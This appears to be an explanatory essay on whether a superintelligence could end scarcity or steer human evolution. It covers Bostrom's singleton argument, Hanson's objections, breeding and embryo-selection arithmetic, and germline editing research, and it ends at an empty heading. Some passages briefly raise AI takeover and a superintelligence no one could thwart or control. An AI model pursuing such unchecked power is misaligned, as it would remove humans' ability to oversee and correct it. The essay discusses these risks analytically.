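# Whether a superintelligence could steer human evolution or a post-scarcity future, and whether it would

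## What it would mean for a machine to steer humanity's future

A superintelligence is an artificial system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive task. There is no sign that anyone has built one, but people have argued for decades about how such a system could help or harm humanity. Two of the boldest long-run expectations are that it could end material scarcity, so that people have what they need with little or no work, and that it could take charge of human evolution and determine which inherited traits become common. Sceptics reply that it would lack the means, or would have no reason to use them for human benefit. The dispute draws on computer science, population genetics, economics and political philosophy. People on different sides often use the same words for different things, so their arguments depend heavily on how they define their terms.

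### Superintelligence

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes an early definition by the mathematician I. J. Good, who described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Later writers tend to repeat the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition. In his 2014 wording, cited in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The longer quotation in *AI as IA* (2025) shows that Bostrom left open how anyone would build a superintelligence and whether it would be conscious. *AI as IA* also distinguishes general superintelligence from the narrow kind. Its narrow examples are Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi,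 which play far better than people but have no such skill outside their games.

A newer and stricter definition, in Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), compares the machine with large organisations of humans instead of with individuals. This is probably the better comparison for steering, because anyone who wants to change a country's future has to deal with ministries, companies and churches, and a machine that could outthink any single official might still lose to a competent civil service.

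None of these definitions includes benevolence or power. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* points out that the argument for superintelligence being dangerous assumes that intelligence does not imply benevolence, whereas a Kantian tradition holds that more rational beings also understand better what is moral. A superintelligence would not automatically have factories, laboratories or an army, and whether its intelligence would lead to them is open to argument.

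Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", a warning that Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* covered along with new demands in the US Congress for a ban. His statement is a forecast, since superintelligence remains hypothetical and has no agreed technical threshold, according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*. Current systems write code, run experiments and solve advanced problems in mathematics. An unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude recently improved a bound related to the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. But current systems still make basic errors in long projects and generate false information, and none has yet developed its own successor without people.

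### Human evolution and cultural evolution

Human evolution is change over generations in the inherited traits of human populations. It happens when carriers of some genetic variants leave more descendants than others, or when chance or migration alters the mix of variants. In biology, fitness means a type's success in leaving copies or descendants in a given environment. It does not measure worth, so a variant that made people miserable but inclined them to have more children would have high fitness.

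Cultural evolution is change in what people learn from one another, such as languages, religions, recipes and ideas about how many children a family should have. Genes pass from parent to child once a generation, whereas a belief can pass between any two people within hours. The two processes also affect each other. For example, where people learned to farm dairy animals, gene variants for digesting milk in adulthood became an advantage and spread. A claim that a machine could "direct evolution" may therefore be about heredity, customs, or customs that later alter heredity, and these change over very different timescales.

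### Influence and steering

Imagine a video service whose recommendation system picks clips to keep people watching. It does this so well that young adults go out less and fewer couples form, and over ten years the country's birth rate falls from 1.6 children per woman to 1.5. The system has influenced reproduction, and if the people who stayed at home differed genetically from those who went out, it has also influenced human evolution a little. But it would have picked clips the same way if the rate had risen to 1.7, because births play no part in how it picks them.

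Steering here means acting on a population or society to bring about a chosen long-run outcome, and correcting course when it drifts. A system might, for example, aim for 2.1 children per woman, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself without immigration. It would read the birth registers, estimate how couples respond to rents, parental leave and child payments, and adjust the child payments to keep the rate near the target. If a recession pushed the rate down to 1.4, the system would raise the payments, and if the rate then overshot to 2.3, it would trim them.

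The simplest rule that would do this fits on one line:

next year's payment = this year's payment + k × (target rate − actual rate)

Here k is a positive number that sets how strongly the system reacts. If k is 1,000 dollars and the rate is half a child below target, the payment goes up by 500 dollars. For the video service, k is zero because its behaviour doesn't respond to births, however much they change.

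The rule also shows why a system needs a model of the world that predicts the effects of its own actions, and can't just react. A couple who respond to this year's payment have a child next year at the earliest, and perhaps several years later. A system with a large k that did not account for this delay would keep raising payments while the extra children were already on their way, overshoot, then cut payments too far, and swing back and forth.

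Steering therefore takes a goal, a model, ways to change the outcome, feedback on the result, and enough power to stop others from undoing it. A system that has a model but no way to change the outcome can only forecast, and one that can act but gets no feedback can't tell whether its action worked. The goal need not involve desires or feelings (a thermostat has a goal in this sense), and the parts need not all belong to one system. If a parliament picks the target and officials set the payments on a machine's advice, the parliament is steering and the machine is its instrument.

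Power is the hardest requirement to meet when steering human evolution. Human generations last 25 years or more, so a programme to change an inherited trait across a population may have to survive many changes of government, as well as wars, shifts in taste and parents' objections. Rival states can refuse to take part, and migration can dilute the effects of one country's programme.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, so nobody could undo its work. It would also have effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic could qualify, as could a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom even counts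 a moral code that enforced itself everywhere, provided that it coordinated what people did. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

Bostrom allows for a singleton with as much internal variety as a liberal democracy, and for one that is a machine enforcing a few background conditions and otherwise goes unnoticed. Superintelligence and singleton are separate ideas, because a world with several rival superintelligences would have no singleton, and a human world state could be a singleton without any advanced machine. Bostrom also suggests that a singleton could affect evolution by deliberately changing which traits have high fitness.

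### Post-scarcity from Marx to the AI companies

Post-scarcity, in the usual weak sense, is a condition in which people can satisfy their basic needs and most of their other material wants with little or no labour. In the strong sense, nothing would be scarce at all. An April 2026 column in the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun describes the weak sense as the original one, but also quotes technology leaders who come close to the strong one. They say the only things still scarce would be unique works of art and whatever people make scarce on purpose. Positional goods, which people value for rank or exclusivity, are an obstacle to strong post-scarcity because more production cannot give everyone the best site in the city.

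Karl Marx thought abundance had to come before free distribution. In *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, written in 1875, he expected a communist society that had just emerged from capitalism to keep paying workers by the hour. After deductions for worn-out equipment, schools, health services and people unable to work, each worker would get a certificate for the hours worked and use it to draw goods that had taken the same number of hours to make. He saw this as flawed because a strong worker would earn more than a weak one, and a worker with several children would have to stretch the same pay further. Society could give to each according to his needs only in a "higher phase", when productive forces were far greater and labour had become something people wanted to do. Marx also insisted that the distribution of consumer goods depends on who owns the means of producing them. He gave machinery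 a larger part in his notebooks, the *Grundrisse*. In a passage reproduced on the website For Work / Against Work, he argues that once direct labour stops being the main source of wealth, labour time can no longer measure wealth, and production for exchange breaks down.

The British economist John Maynard Keynes expected compound growth to bring abundance without a revolution. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he calculated that capital growing at 2 per cent a year would multiply about seven and a half times in a century, and he predicted that living standards in progressive countries would rise between four and eight times. He thought this might solve the economic problem because people's absolute needs, which they feel whatever their neighbours have, could be met. But he also recognised relative needs, which people feel only in so far as satisfying them puts them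 above their neighbours. These may be insatiable, since they rise with the general level. Keynes was therefore forecasting post-scarcity in the weak sense, and relative needs are a good reason to doubt the strong one.

In the essay, Keynes also assumed no important increase in population, and he listed "our power to control population" first among four things that would govern the pace of progress, ahead of avoiding wars, trusting science and accumulating capital. He thought human impulses and instincts had evolved for the struggle for subsistence, so winning it would deprive people of their traditional purpose. He feared a general "nervous breakdown", and suggested a fifteen-hour week partly because most people would need some work to be content.

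That week never came. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that. On that reading, Keynes was wrong more about who would get the gains than about whether there would be any.

Murray Bookchin, an American anarchist, turned post-scarcity into a political programme. In *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (1971), he argued that machines which make other machines had brought humanity to the "threshold" of a post-scarcity society. He stressed "threshold" because existing society had not realised what its technology made possible. He wrote that equating post-scarcity with a large quantity of goods would be as absurd as regarding a living organism as a large quantity of chemicals. He counted the insecurity that class and hierarchy produce as part of scarcity, and he thought ending scarcity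 meant abolishing private property and the state. His definition is more demanding than the weak sense, but in a different way from the strong sense, because it requires freedom and security as well as goods.

The best-known claims today come from people who own or finance the machines. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, predicted an "age of abundance" at a White House event in September 2026, as Hilotin reported in *Elon Musk* (2026). He calls saving for the distant future "pointless" in Gulf News' *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction*. The investor Vinod Khosla thinks money may not matter in 2036, but "only if the politics permits", a condition that Lichtenberg (2026) contrasts with Musk's optimism in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*. According to the column in Kyunghyang Shinmun, Bookchin and Marx thought abundance would reach everyone only after a change of ownership,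 whereas those who now want to accelerate AI expect capitalism to deliver it, and sooner if capitalism speeds up. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh, writing in Arab News in October 2026, finds the weak version plausible but expects money and status to still matter to anyone who wants more than their neighbours have, which is the relative need Keynes described.

### Could it, would it, and who decides

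Writers who predict or dismiss a machine-led future often treat three separate questions as one. *Could it?* concerns what a superintelligence would be able to change in human heredity, the economy or relations between states, and how long the changes would take. *Would it?* concerns how a capable system would behave, including whether it would pursue ends other than human ones or leave humanity alone. *Who decides?* concerns who sets the target, who owns the machines and who can call a halt.

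What a superintelligence could do, what it would do, and who would benefit are separate questions. A system might be able to rewrite human heredity and never do it. It might faithfully serve only its owners. People might agree on a fair way to share the output of robots that never get built. Musk's advice about savings rests on a forecast about production. Even if that forecast is right, a person with no savings benefits only if somebody arranges for them to receive a share, which is why Gulf News asks who will own the machines.

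Developers call a system aligned when its goals and conduct match what they, its users or humanity intend. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* warns that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The company proposes limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, which could loosen as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. It leaves "society" to decide how far superintelligence should ultimately surpass people.

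## The argument that only a single world power could control evolution

A singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-maker at the top, could keep up a programme to change human heredity for as long as it took. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) made the stronger claim that if evolution is heading somewhere bad, only a singleton could change its course. He argues that nobody has good grounds for confidence that evolution won't go badly, though he doesn't predict that it will, and he works out what would follow if it did.

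### Why past progress is weak evidence

Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. The view is that evolution has led from mindless organisms to consciousness, language and reason, that technology has carried this trend further, and that we can therefore trust the trend to continue.

One objection is that life's past success may be luck. Suppose life dies out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it begins, before observers evolve. The few planets with observers would still have a long history of success. People on Earth would see the same history whether the odds had been good or terrible, so they can't infer the odds from it. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect.

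He relies mostly on his other objection, which is that selection may favour different things in future even if the rise of intelligence was nearly inevitable. Life could keep getting more complex while everything people value disappears.

People today are poorly adapted to the conditions they live in. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate all the sperm he could to sperm banks. Few men do, because evolution gave people a desire for sex and for raising children, but no strong desire for descendants as such. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium. If technology and society stopped changing, he would expect selection to favor traits that lead to more children, perhaps a direct wish for descendants or an instinctive dislike of birth control. Culture might raise birth rates sooner. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, averaged nine children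 per woman in the studies he cites. Small families and plentiful leisure may be temporary. Rising income per head may be too, because it requires output to grow faster than population.

### Two ways for it to go wrong

Bostrom's scenarios involve uploads, which are human minds scanned from brains and run on computers. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would need no childhood, so a population of uploads might double in days.

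In the scenario of the mindless outsourcers, uploads rent abilities from specialist modules instead of using their own. An upload first rents arithmetic because a module does it more cheaply, then language, and finally lets an "executive-module" read its goals and run its life. Modules built to a common standard work together more easily and earn more, which pushes everyone towards the standard. Uploads that still do their own thinking lose ground to the rest. The end state could be a rich and very clever society with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom worries that nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth, though he has no objection to minds made of silicon. He admits that modules might work best in bundles about the size of a human mind, in which case minds like ours would survive, but he sees no reason to count on it.

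In the other scenario, the workers are conscious, but the activities that make life worth living have disappeared. Humour, dancing, friendship and sport helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but they may not help anyone in an economy that rewards endless dull work on "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Bostrom uses the word *eudaemonic* for agents that keep their consciousness and their hobbies. He says rivals could outcompete them in two senses. The eudaemonic agents might lose their resources to the rivals and die out, or they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth shrank towards nothing. He counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because the rivals would use up space, matter and sunlight that could have supported better lives.

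### From prevention to taxes, and from taxes to a singleton

People could try to stop unwanted types from arising. This looks feasible for copying errors, since error-correcting codes could keep copies of uploads exact, and good enough gene technology could check every embryo for unwanted mutations. But new types also come from recombined modules, enhancements with unexpected effects, ordinary growing up and new ideas. A society that ruled out all of these would have to ban experiments and reforms, and Bostrom finds such a static world undesirable in itself. The ban would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily upload, copy themselves many times and give up leisure to make more copies. He sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. Prevention can therefore only supplement other measures, for example through laws against building powerful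 AIs that are hostile to human values.

The remaining option is to change which types are fit. Fitness depends on the environment, which for people includes laws and other people's attitudes. Bostrom rejects the objection that this would prop up the unfit, because the way a society is organised already affects who is fit. He prefers to subsidise eudaemonic minds and tax outsourcing enough for those minds to keep thriving. A ban on outsourcing would be crude and would prevent it even for the tasks it does best. Other types could stay, and some would be welcome. Robots without feelings, for example, might create so much wealth that eudaemonic agents ended up with more in total.

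Bostrom gives three reasons why people who value music and friendship might need a subsidy to live a good life, even though they can spend their own money on these things. Powerful rivals might take their wealth, openly in a coup or quietly through biased legislation. Values might also drift, with a few more people in each generation adopting a life of constant work. Finally, a distant future with flourishing minds is a public good. A million people may want it, but each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference and spends the money on something else.

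The argument calls for a singleton because competition between countries would undermine the tax. If one country taxes and subsidises while its neighbour doesn't, selection stops within the first country but resumes between the two. The neighbour puts everything into growth and pulls ahead, and in the long run the taxing country becomes marginal, disappears or drops its policy. Its leaders may foresee this and drop the policy well before their country is overtaken. A singleton would have no competitors, so it could keep the policy indefinitely.

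A superintelligence with overwhelming power is only one of Bostrom's possible singletons; a stable alliance of leading powers would also qualify. But a superintelligence that shared the world with equals would be in the same position as the taxing country.

### The same argument in numbers

Bostrom gives no model, but a small one shows how the argument works. Suppose the eudaemonic type grows at 2 per cent a period and its rival at 5 per cent, both compounding continuously, and the eudaemonic type starts with 99 per cent of the total. After t periods, the size of the slower type divided by the size of the faster one is:

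ratio = 99 × e^(−0.03t)

Only the gap of 3 percentage points between the growth rates affects how the ratio changes. The two types are equal in size at t = ln(99) / 0.03, or about 153 periods. After about 306 periods, the slower type's share is down to 1 per cent, although it has grown to roughly 460 times its original size. It loses only share while there is room for both to grow. After that, one type can grow only at the other's expense.

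If a period is a human generation of 25 years, the two types take about 3,800 years to become equal. If it is a day, as it might be for uploads, they take five months.

Suppose a single power keeps the two types at half each. Each period it takes 1.5 per cent of the faster half's size and gives it to the slower half, so that both grow at 3.5 per cent. Inside its borders this works for as long as the power lasts. But an untaxed rival made up only of the faster type grows at 5 per cent, so the power's size relative to that rival halves about every 46 periods (ln(2) / 0.015). If they start out equal, the power has about 1 per cent of their combined total after 306 periods, the same share the slower type fell to without help. Without the rival, the policy's only drawback would be somewhat slower growth.

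The argument depends heavily on the size of the gap in growth rates. A power that kept only a tenth of its population eudaemonic would grow at 4.7 per cent, and its relative size would take about 231 periods to halve. If the valued traits did not slow growth, there would be no gap and no need for a singleton.

### Are the valued traits costly?

Bostrom considers whether activities such as poetry, parties and jokes might help future minds compete. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy peacock can carry, so it is hard to fake. These activities may likewise show off health, status or resources, and future minds might keep them for that purpose. Bostrom raises several objections. Many natural displays exist to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need. Auditors might inspect a mind directly and certify its qualities, much as lenders today trust bank statements more than Rolex watches.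 And some displays have little value in themselves, such as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their wealth. These objections make display a weak safeguard, but they don't show that the traits would be a disadvantage, and Bostrom accepts that the possibility is hard to rule out.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is the best-known critic of singletons in this debate, but he accepts much of this argument's premise. In *On Evolved Values*, a blog post from December 2021, he argued that selection favours creatures that act as if they valued having many descendants. He added a note conceding that maximising reproduction might in some conditions also maximise other things people want, but he thought those conditions would be hard to maintain for long. He partly changed his mind in *More On Evolved Values*, where he compares the conscious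 mind to a press secretary who professes values that make a good impression. Descendants might then keep talking about love and beauty, even if such talk didn't guide what they did.

Consciousness is harder to judge. When Bostrom's paper reached a futurist mailing list, Jeff Medina argued that removing experience from a mind would gain nothing, since blind people are no fitter than sighted ones. Wilson (2004) replied that subjective experience reflects poor access to one's own workings, and that a mind without this flaw would do more with the same computing power. Neither had evidence from a mind of the relevant kind. Writers also disagree about whether uploads would be people. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan complained that Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, about an economy of copied minds, simply assumes that they are as human as we are. If they aren't, the loss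 Bostrom fears could begin when uploads replace biological people, before any upload outsources anything.

Farming is the best historical evidence that competition can override welfare. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi points out that early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers. But farming got more food from each piece of land, so farmers were more numerous and tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Assadi calls such a result an evolutionary future, one that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. Nuclear power is evidence on the other side. Many countries restrict it more tightly than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer. Assadi thinks these countries could probably become more competitive by relaxing the rules, yet the restrictions persist. Assadi suspects that technology now changes too fast for selection to weed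 out such practices, and that selection could catch up if progress slowed.

One commenter on *Singletons Rule OK*, a 2008 post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought there might also be too little time for selection to do much. If there are 10²² reachable stars, settling them all by repeated doubling takes only about 73 generations. That may be too few for new types to evolve, but it is plenty for selection among types that already exist. In the example above, the faster type catches up after only 11 of its own doublings.

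### Is property insecure?

If eudaemonic agents could keep what they owned, their rivals' growth might never hurt them. Bostrom doubts that they could, and considers what would happen if the two kinds fought. Ecology suggests that the less efficient kind would die out. But unlike plants or animals, these agents could form alliances, and he sees no reason why all the eudaemonic agents would be on one side. Advanced minds might be able to commit permanently to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan their minds and control their motives. Rival coalitions would then compete for uncommitted members, and some eudaemonic agents would get good terms from the eventual winners, who could never go back on the deal.

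This is a concession, because eudaemonic agents could then survive without anyone setting out to build a singleton. Bostrom replies that war would be a costly, risky and indirect way to reach the same result. The winning alliance would enforce basic laws on its members and have to keep its internal evolution in check, so it would be a kind of singleton.

His fallback argument is weaker. Even if property were secure, he would regret that faster-growing rivals would reach the unclaimed resources of space first. Anyone who thinks it is a terrible loss when a good life never begins will agree with him, but someone who mainly wants existing people and their descendants to live well might be satisfied with a safe population that had grown 460-fold, even if it was only 1 per cent of the total.

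### Would anything short of a singleton do?

Assadi's paper is the closest published test of the claim that only a single world power could control evolution. It describes three conditions, each of which could in principle stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defence.

Assadi's example of coordination is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves, without the state. For defence, Assadi points to the Andaman Islanders, who could keep hunting and gathering because for a long time farmers had no ships that could reach them. A power that nobody can conquer can survive falling behind. In the earlier example, it could shrink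 to 1 per cent of the total and still keep its half-and-half mix.

Assadi combines the three into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. The bound is the probability that there is no world government, times the probability that coordination then fails, times the probability that defence then has no strong advantage. It assumes that at least one of the three is necessary to prevent an evolutionary future, and it sets aside human extinction and a takeover by AI. Assadi recommends no particular figures, but someone who gives each failure an even chance must put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5 per cent or higher. To get below 1 per cent, a person would need to think each safeguard about 80 per cent likely to appear if the earlier ones had failed.

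Bostrom's claim looks narrower in these terms. He counts a stable alliance, or even a widely shared moral code that enforces itself, as a singleton, so strong enough coordination would meet his requirement by definition. One commenter under *Singletons Rule OK* objected that on such a broad definition "we are already in a singleton". The real disagreement is about defence, which Bostrom's paper discusses only briefly.

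Another possibility is to compete first and enjoy the results later. Assadi traces this idea to Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, and names Brian Tomasik as a sceptic. A patient eudaemonic group could work as hard as its rivals, grow at 5 per cent, and turn to music and friendship once it was safe from attack. That would remove the difference in growth on which Bostrom's argument rests. But the group would have to put off most of what it valued, possibly for a very long time, without ceasing to value it, and a safe period would have to arrive. Assadi's most dependable candidate for bringing one about is the expansion of the universe, which will put groups of galaxies out of one another's reach in tens of billions of years.

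### What a single power would risk

Hanson objects mainly to the proposed remedy, global governance. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he suggests that it could speed up decay in the whole world system. *Dangers of Competent Governance* proposes a mechanism. When governments were weak, societies had to compete, and competition weeded out harmful customs. Stronger government would let a society manage with less competition and drift into dysfunction. This makes Hanson uncomfortable because he invented futarchy, in which voters choose measurable goals and betting markets choose the policies, and he expects it to govern much better than existing systems. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagines a world futarchy whose goal is to preserve itself while pleasing its residents. It might suppress every rival while culture drifts and the population shrinks "comfortably toward extinction".

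Hanson and Bostrom use partly different standards. Hanson judges governance partly by how well a society survives and spreads, while Bostrom fears that what survives and spreads may be worthless. Bostrom would count a galaxy full of joyless workers as a failure even though it would meet Hanson's standard of adaptiveness. But both would count a singleton that declined into extinction as a failure, and Bostrom's argument doesn't show that a singleton would choose its taxes and subsidies wisely.

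Bostrom himself warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. His paper on singletons notes that when a single state goes bad today, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake or invade it, and reformers can see from better-run countries what is possible. A bad singleton would face none of these checks. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* makes the same point about emigration. Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, adds that a global totalitarian state could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might help it stay in power. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could keep a variety of societies within it as protection, but this would work only if the singleton were good.

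In the 2008 thread, Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose the kind, but he was wary of the total war that creating one might require. Assadi suggests that if competition has shaped history more than deliberate choices have, a deliberate choice to stop competition may not achieve much either.

Another commenter in that thread thought moral uncertainty favoured a singleton, because a singleton can dissolve itself, while a wave of replicators spreading through space can't be recalled. That is a good argument for a singleton willing to step down, but Bostrom thinks one with good enough surveillance and control over minds might last forever.

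## How human heredity could be changed on purpose, and how fast

Anyone who tried to change human heredity, whether a singleton or a single country, could influence how many children different people have, which embryos parents implant, or the DNA in those embryos. These methods act only on people who haven't been born yet, which limits their speed however clever the planner is.

### Who has how many children

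Farmers have changed crops and animals for thousands of years by choosing which ones breed. Breeders predict the result with a short formula, the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the average of a trait among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus the average for their whole generation. Heritability, h², is here the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on. R, the response, is how far the average moves from one generation to the next if the environment stays the same.

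Suppose a government pays people who are high in some trait to have larger families, and as a result the number of children people have rises by 10 per cent of the average for each standard deviation of the trait (15 points on an IQ test). S is then 0.1 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.5, the average moves by 0.05 standard deviations a generation, or three-quarters of an IQ point. Moving it by one standard deviation takes 20 generations, or about 540 years at 27 years each.

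Officials would struggle to tell whether the payments were working. Changes in diet, schooling or medicine can easily move an average by more than 0.05 standard deviations in a generation and hide the genetic change. Genetic tests could track the variants themselves, but 20 generations of successors would still have to want the same result.

Stronger selection is much faster. If only the top half of the population had children, which would require stopping the other half, S would be about 0.8, the average would move by 0.4 standard deviations a generation, and the same change would take less than 70 years.

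### Which embryos parents implant

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body, and clinics can test the embryos before implanting one. Clinics already do this to avoid diseases caused by a single gene. Most traits a planner might care about are polygenic, meaning that many genetic variants each have a small effect. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, give the example of height, which researchers have linked to about 12,000 places in the genome. A common variant at any one of them changes height by about a millimetre or less. A polygenic score adds up the variants in a genome, weighting each by its estimated effect.

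If parents implant the embryo with the highest score, the expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo, in standard deviations of the trait, is roughly:

gain = E[max of n] × √(R²/2)

Each embryo's score is like a random draw from a bell curve, and E[max of n] is how far above the middle the best of n draws lands on average. R² is the share of the trait's variation that the score predicts, and is unrelated to the R in the breeder's equation. The formula halves R² because embryos from the same two parents differ less than strangers do. About half the genetic variance lies between families and half within them, according to The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*.

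With 10 embryos, E[max of n] is 1.54. If the score predicts 10 per cent of the variation, the gain is about 1.54 × √0.05 = 0.34 standard deviations, or 5 IQ points. Using 100 embryos would raise the gain to only 0.56 standard deviations.

For a whole population, the gain depends on how many parents take part. If 1 per cent do, the average rises by 0.0034 standard deviations a generation, or a twentieth of an IQ point. At that rate, a gain of one standard deviation takes about 290 generations, or nearly 8,000 years. The mild fertility policy above is about 15 times as fast. If every couple took part and the score kept working, the same gain would take three generations, but every child would have to be conceived by IVF.

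Published estimates are mostly lower than the worked example. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimates an average gain of about 2.5 centimetres of height or 2.5 IQ points, with a wide range of possible outcomes. The researchers also tested height predictions in 28 real families with grown children. The child predicted to be tallest was the tallest in only 7 families and was shorter than the family average in 5, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work*. Losses during IVF reduce the gain further. *Embryo selection*, an online analysis that uses figures from 2016, calculates a gain of about 3 IQ points from choosing the best of 10 embryos, but only 0.39 and 0.68 points in two groups of patients after allowing for failed implantations, miscarriages and other losses.

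Scores have improved since then. The embryo-screening company Herasight claims that its score predicts 16 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability among volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health database. The figure comes from the company's own study, which Aporia's *A new polygenic score for intelligence* describes enthusiastically. Using that figure in the formula would raise the gain from 10 embryos to about 0.43 standard deviations, or 6.5 IQ points. The gain would be smaller for many families because, as *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* explains, scores work best in people who resemble those in the original studies.

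It is also unclear whether selecting embryos prevents much disease. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) reports that the benefit depends on how parents choose. The commentary published with it, *What's the use?* (Fletcher, Wu and Lu, 2021), concludes that there are few benefits. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* compared embryos chosen by breast cancer risk score with those chosen by the usual quality grades. The chosen embryos typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and nobody knows whether that would change a child's health. Professional societies say the method isn't ready for clinics, according to the review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*.

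### Editing DNA directly

Germline editing changes DNA in eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants inherit the change. Unlike selection, it isn't limited to the variants that the two parents carry. Visscher and colleagues modelled how it might affect common diseases if scientists could make several edits at once.

They treat each person as having a liability to a disease, which is a sum of genetic and environmental influences that follows a bell curve. People whose liability is above a threshold get the disease. If a share K of the population gets it, the threshold t is the point on the curve with a share K above it. Replacing risky variants with protective ones lowers a person's expected liability, and the share of edited people who fall ill becomes:

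new share = 1 − Φ(t + shift)

Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given point, and the shift is the total reduction in liability from the edits. For type 2 diabetes, K is 10 per cent and t is 1.28, so the predicted fall to 0.2 per cent corresponds to a shift of about 1.6 standard deviations. A moderate shift can cut cases fifty-fold because it leaves so few people above the threshold.

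| Disease | Lifetime risk without editing | Predicted risk after ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.2% or less |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

The reductions for diabetes and heart disease are so large because strongly protective variants exist but are rare, so almost everyone could benefit from them. Visscher and colleagues predict that only five edits would lower LDL cholesterol, a cause of heart disease, by about five standard deviations. If 1 per cent of the population had those edits, average LDL cholesterol would fall by 0.05 standard deviations, as much as the mild fertility policy would shift the trait it targets in a generation.

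These figures depend on favourable assumptions. The model assumes that variants statistically linked to a disease cause it, though scientists know very few causal variants for common diseases with certainty. It also assumes that effects simply add up, that every edit works, and that future environments resemble today's. If only half the shift carried over to a new environment, the diabetes figure would be about 1.9 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent. If the two largest-effect variants of the ten for heart disease turned out not to be causal, the predicted reduction would drop from about 32-fold to 9.5-fold. Visscher and colleagues say that editing on this scale isn't feasible now, but they think it could be in about 30 years.

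Carmi, Greely and Mitchell (2025) replied in the same issue of *Nature* with *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven*. They accept that the reductions are theoretically possible but argue that the technology carries considerable risk for uncertain benefit. Carmi also co-wrote the 2019 study of embryo selection, so he has questioned the practical value of both methods. The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about how much weight to give a calculation whose assumptions are mostly untested.

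The older editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, cuts both strands of DNA, and embryos repair such cuts badly, sometimes losing whole chromosomes. Base editing changes a single DNA letter and normally cuts only one strand. A team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University tried both tools at the same sites in donated embryos (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, preprint). They targeted PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and a pair of genes for fetal haemoglobin.

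Base editing left the targeted chromosomes intact in all 117 cells checked, with no large deletions. When the editor was injected as a protein, 61 per cent of 77 cells had the PCSK9 edit in both copies of the gene, 23 per cent in one copy and 16 per cent in neither. About a third of these embryos then grew to a later stage. None of the 19 embryos injected with the editor as RNA got that far.

Two problems remained. Seven of nine embryos were mosaics, meaning that their cells did not all carry the same edits. Clinics normally test a few cells from the part of the embryo that becomes the placenta, so the test may not show which edits the baby would have. The editor also changed unintended sites. With the guide molecule for the haemoglobin genes, it altered 11 of 14 suspected sites, and at the worst one it changed 37 per cent of the DNA sequences read. With the guide for PCSK9, it edited one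 unintended site, at a rate below 1 per cent. Jerabek and colleagues call clinical use "premature". The Center for Genetics and Society notes that one of them, Nathan Treff, is chief clinical officer of the embryo-testing company Nucleus Genomics. In June, the University of Cambridge (2026) announced work by a second team, which used base editing to study the NANOG gene in early embryos and also found mosaicism and unintended edits.

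This work falls far short of the ten edits in the model. If each edit independently succeeded in both gene copies in 61 per cent of cells, fewer than 1 cell in 100 would carry all ten in both copies.

### The law and the companies

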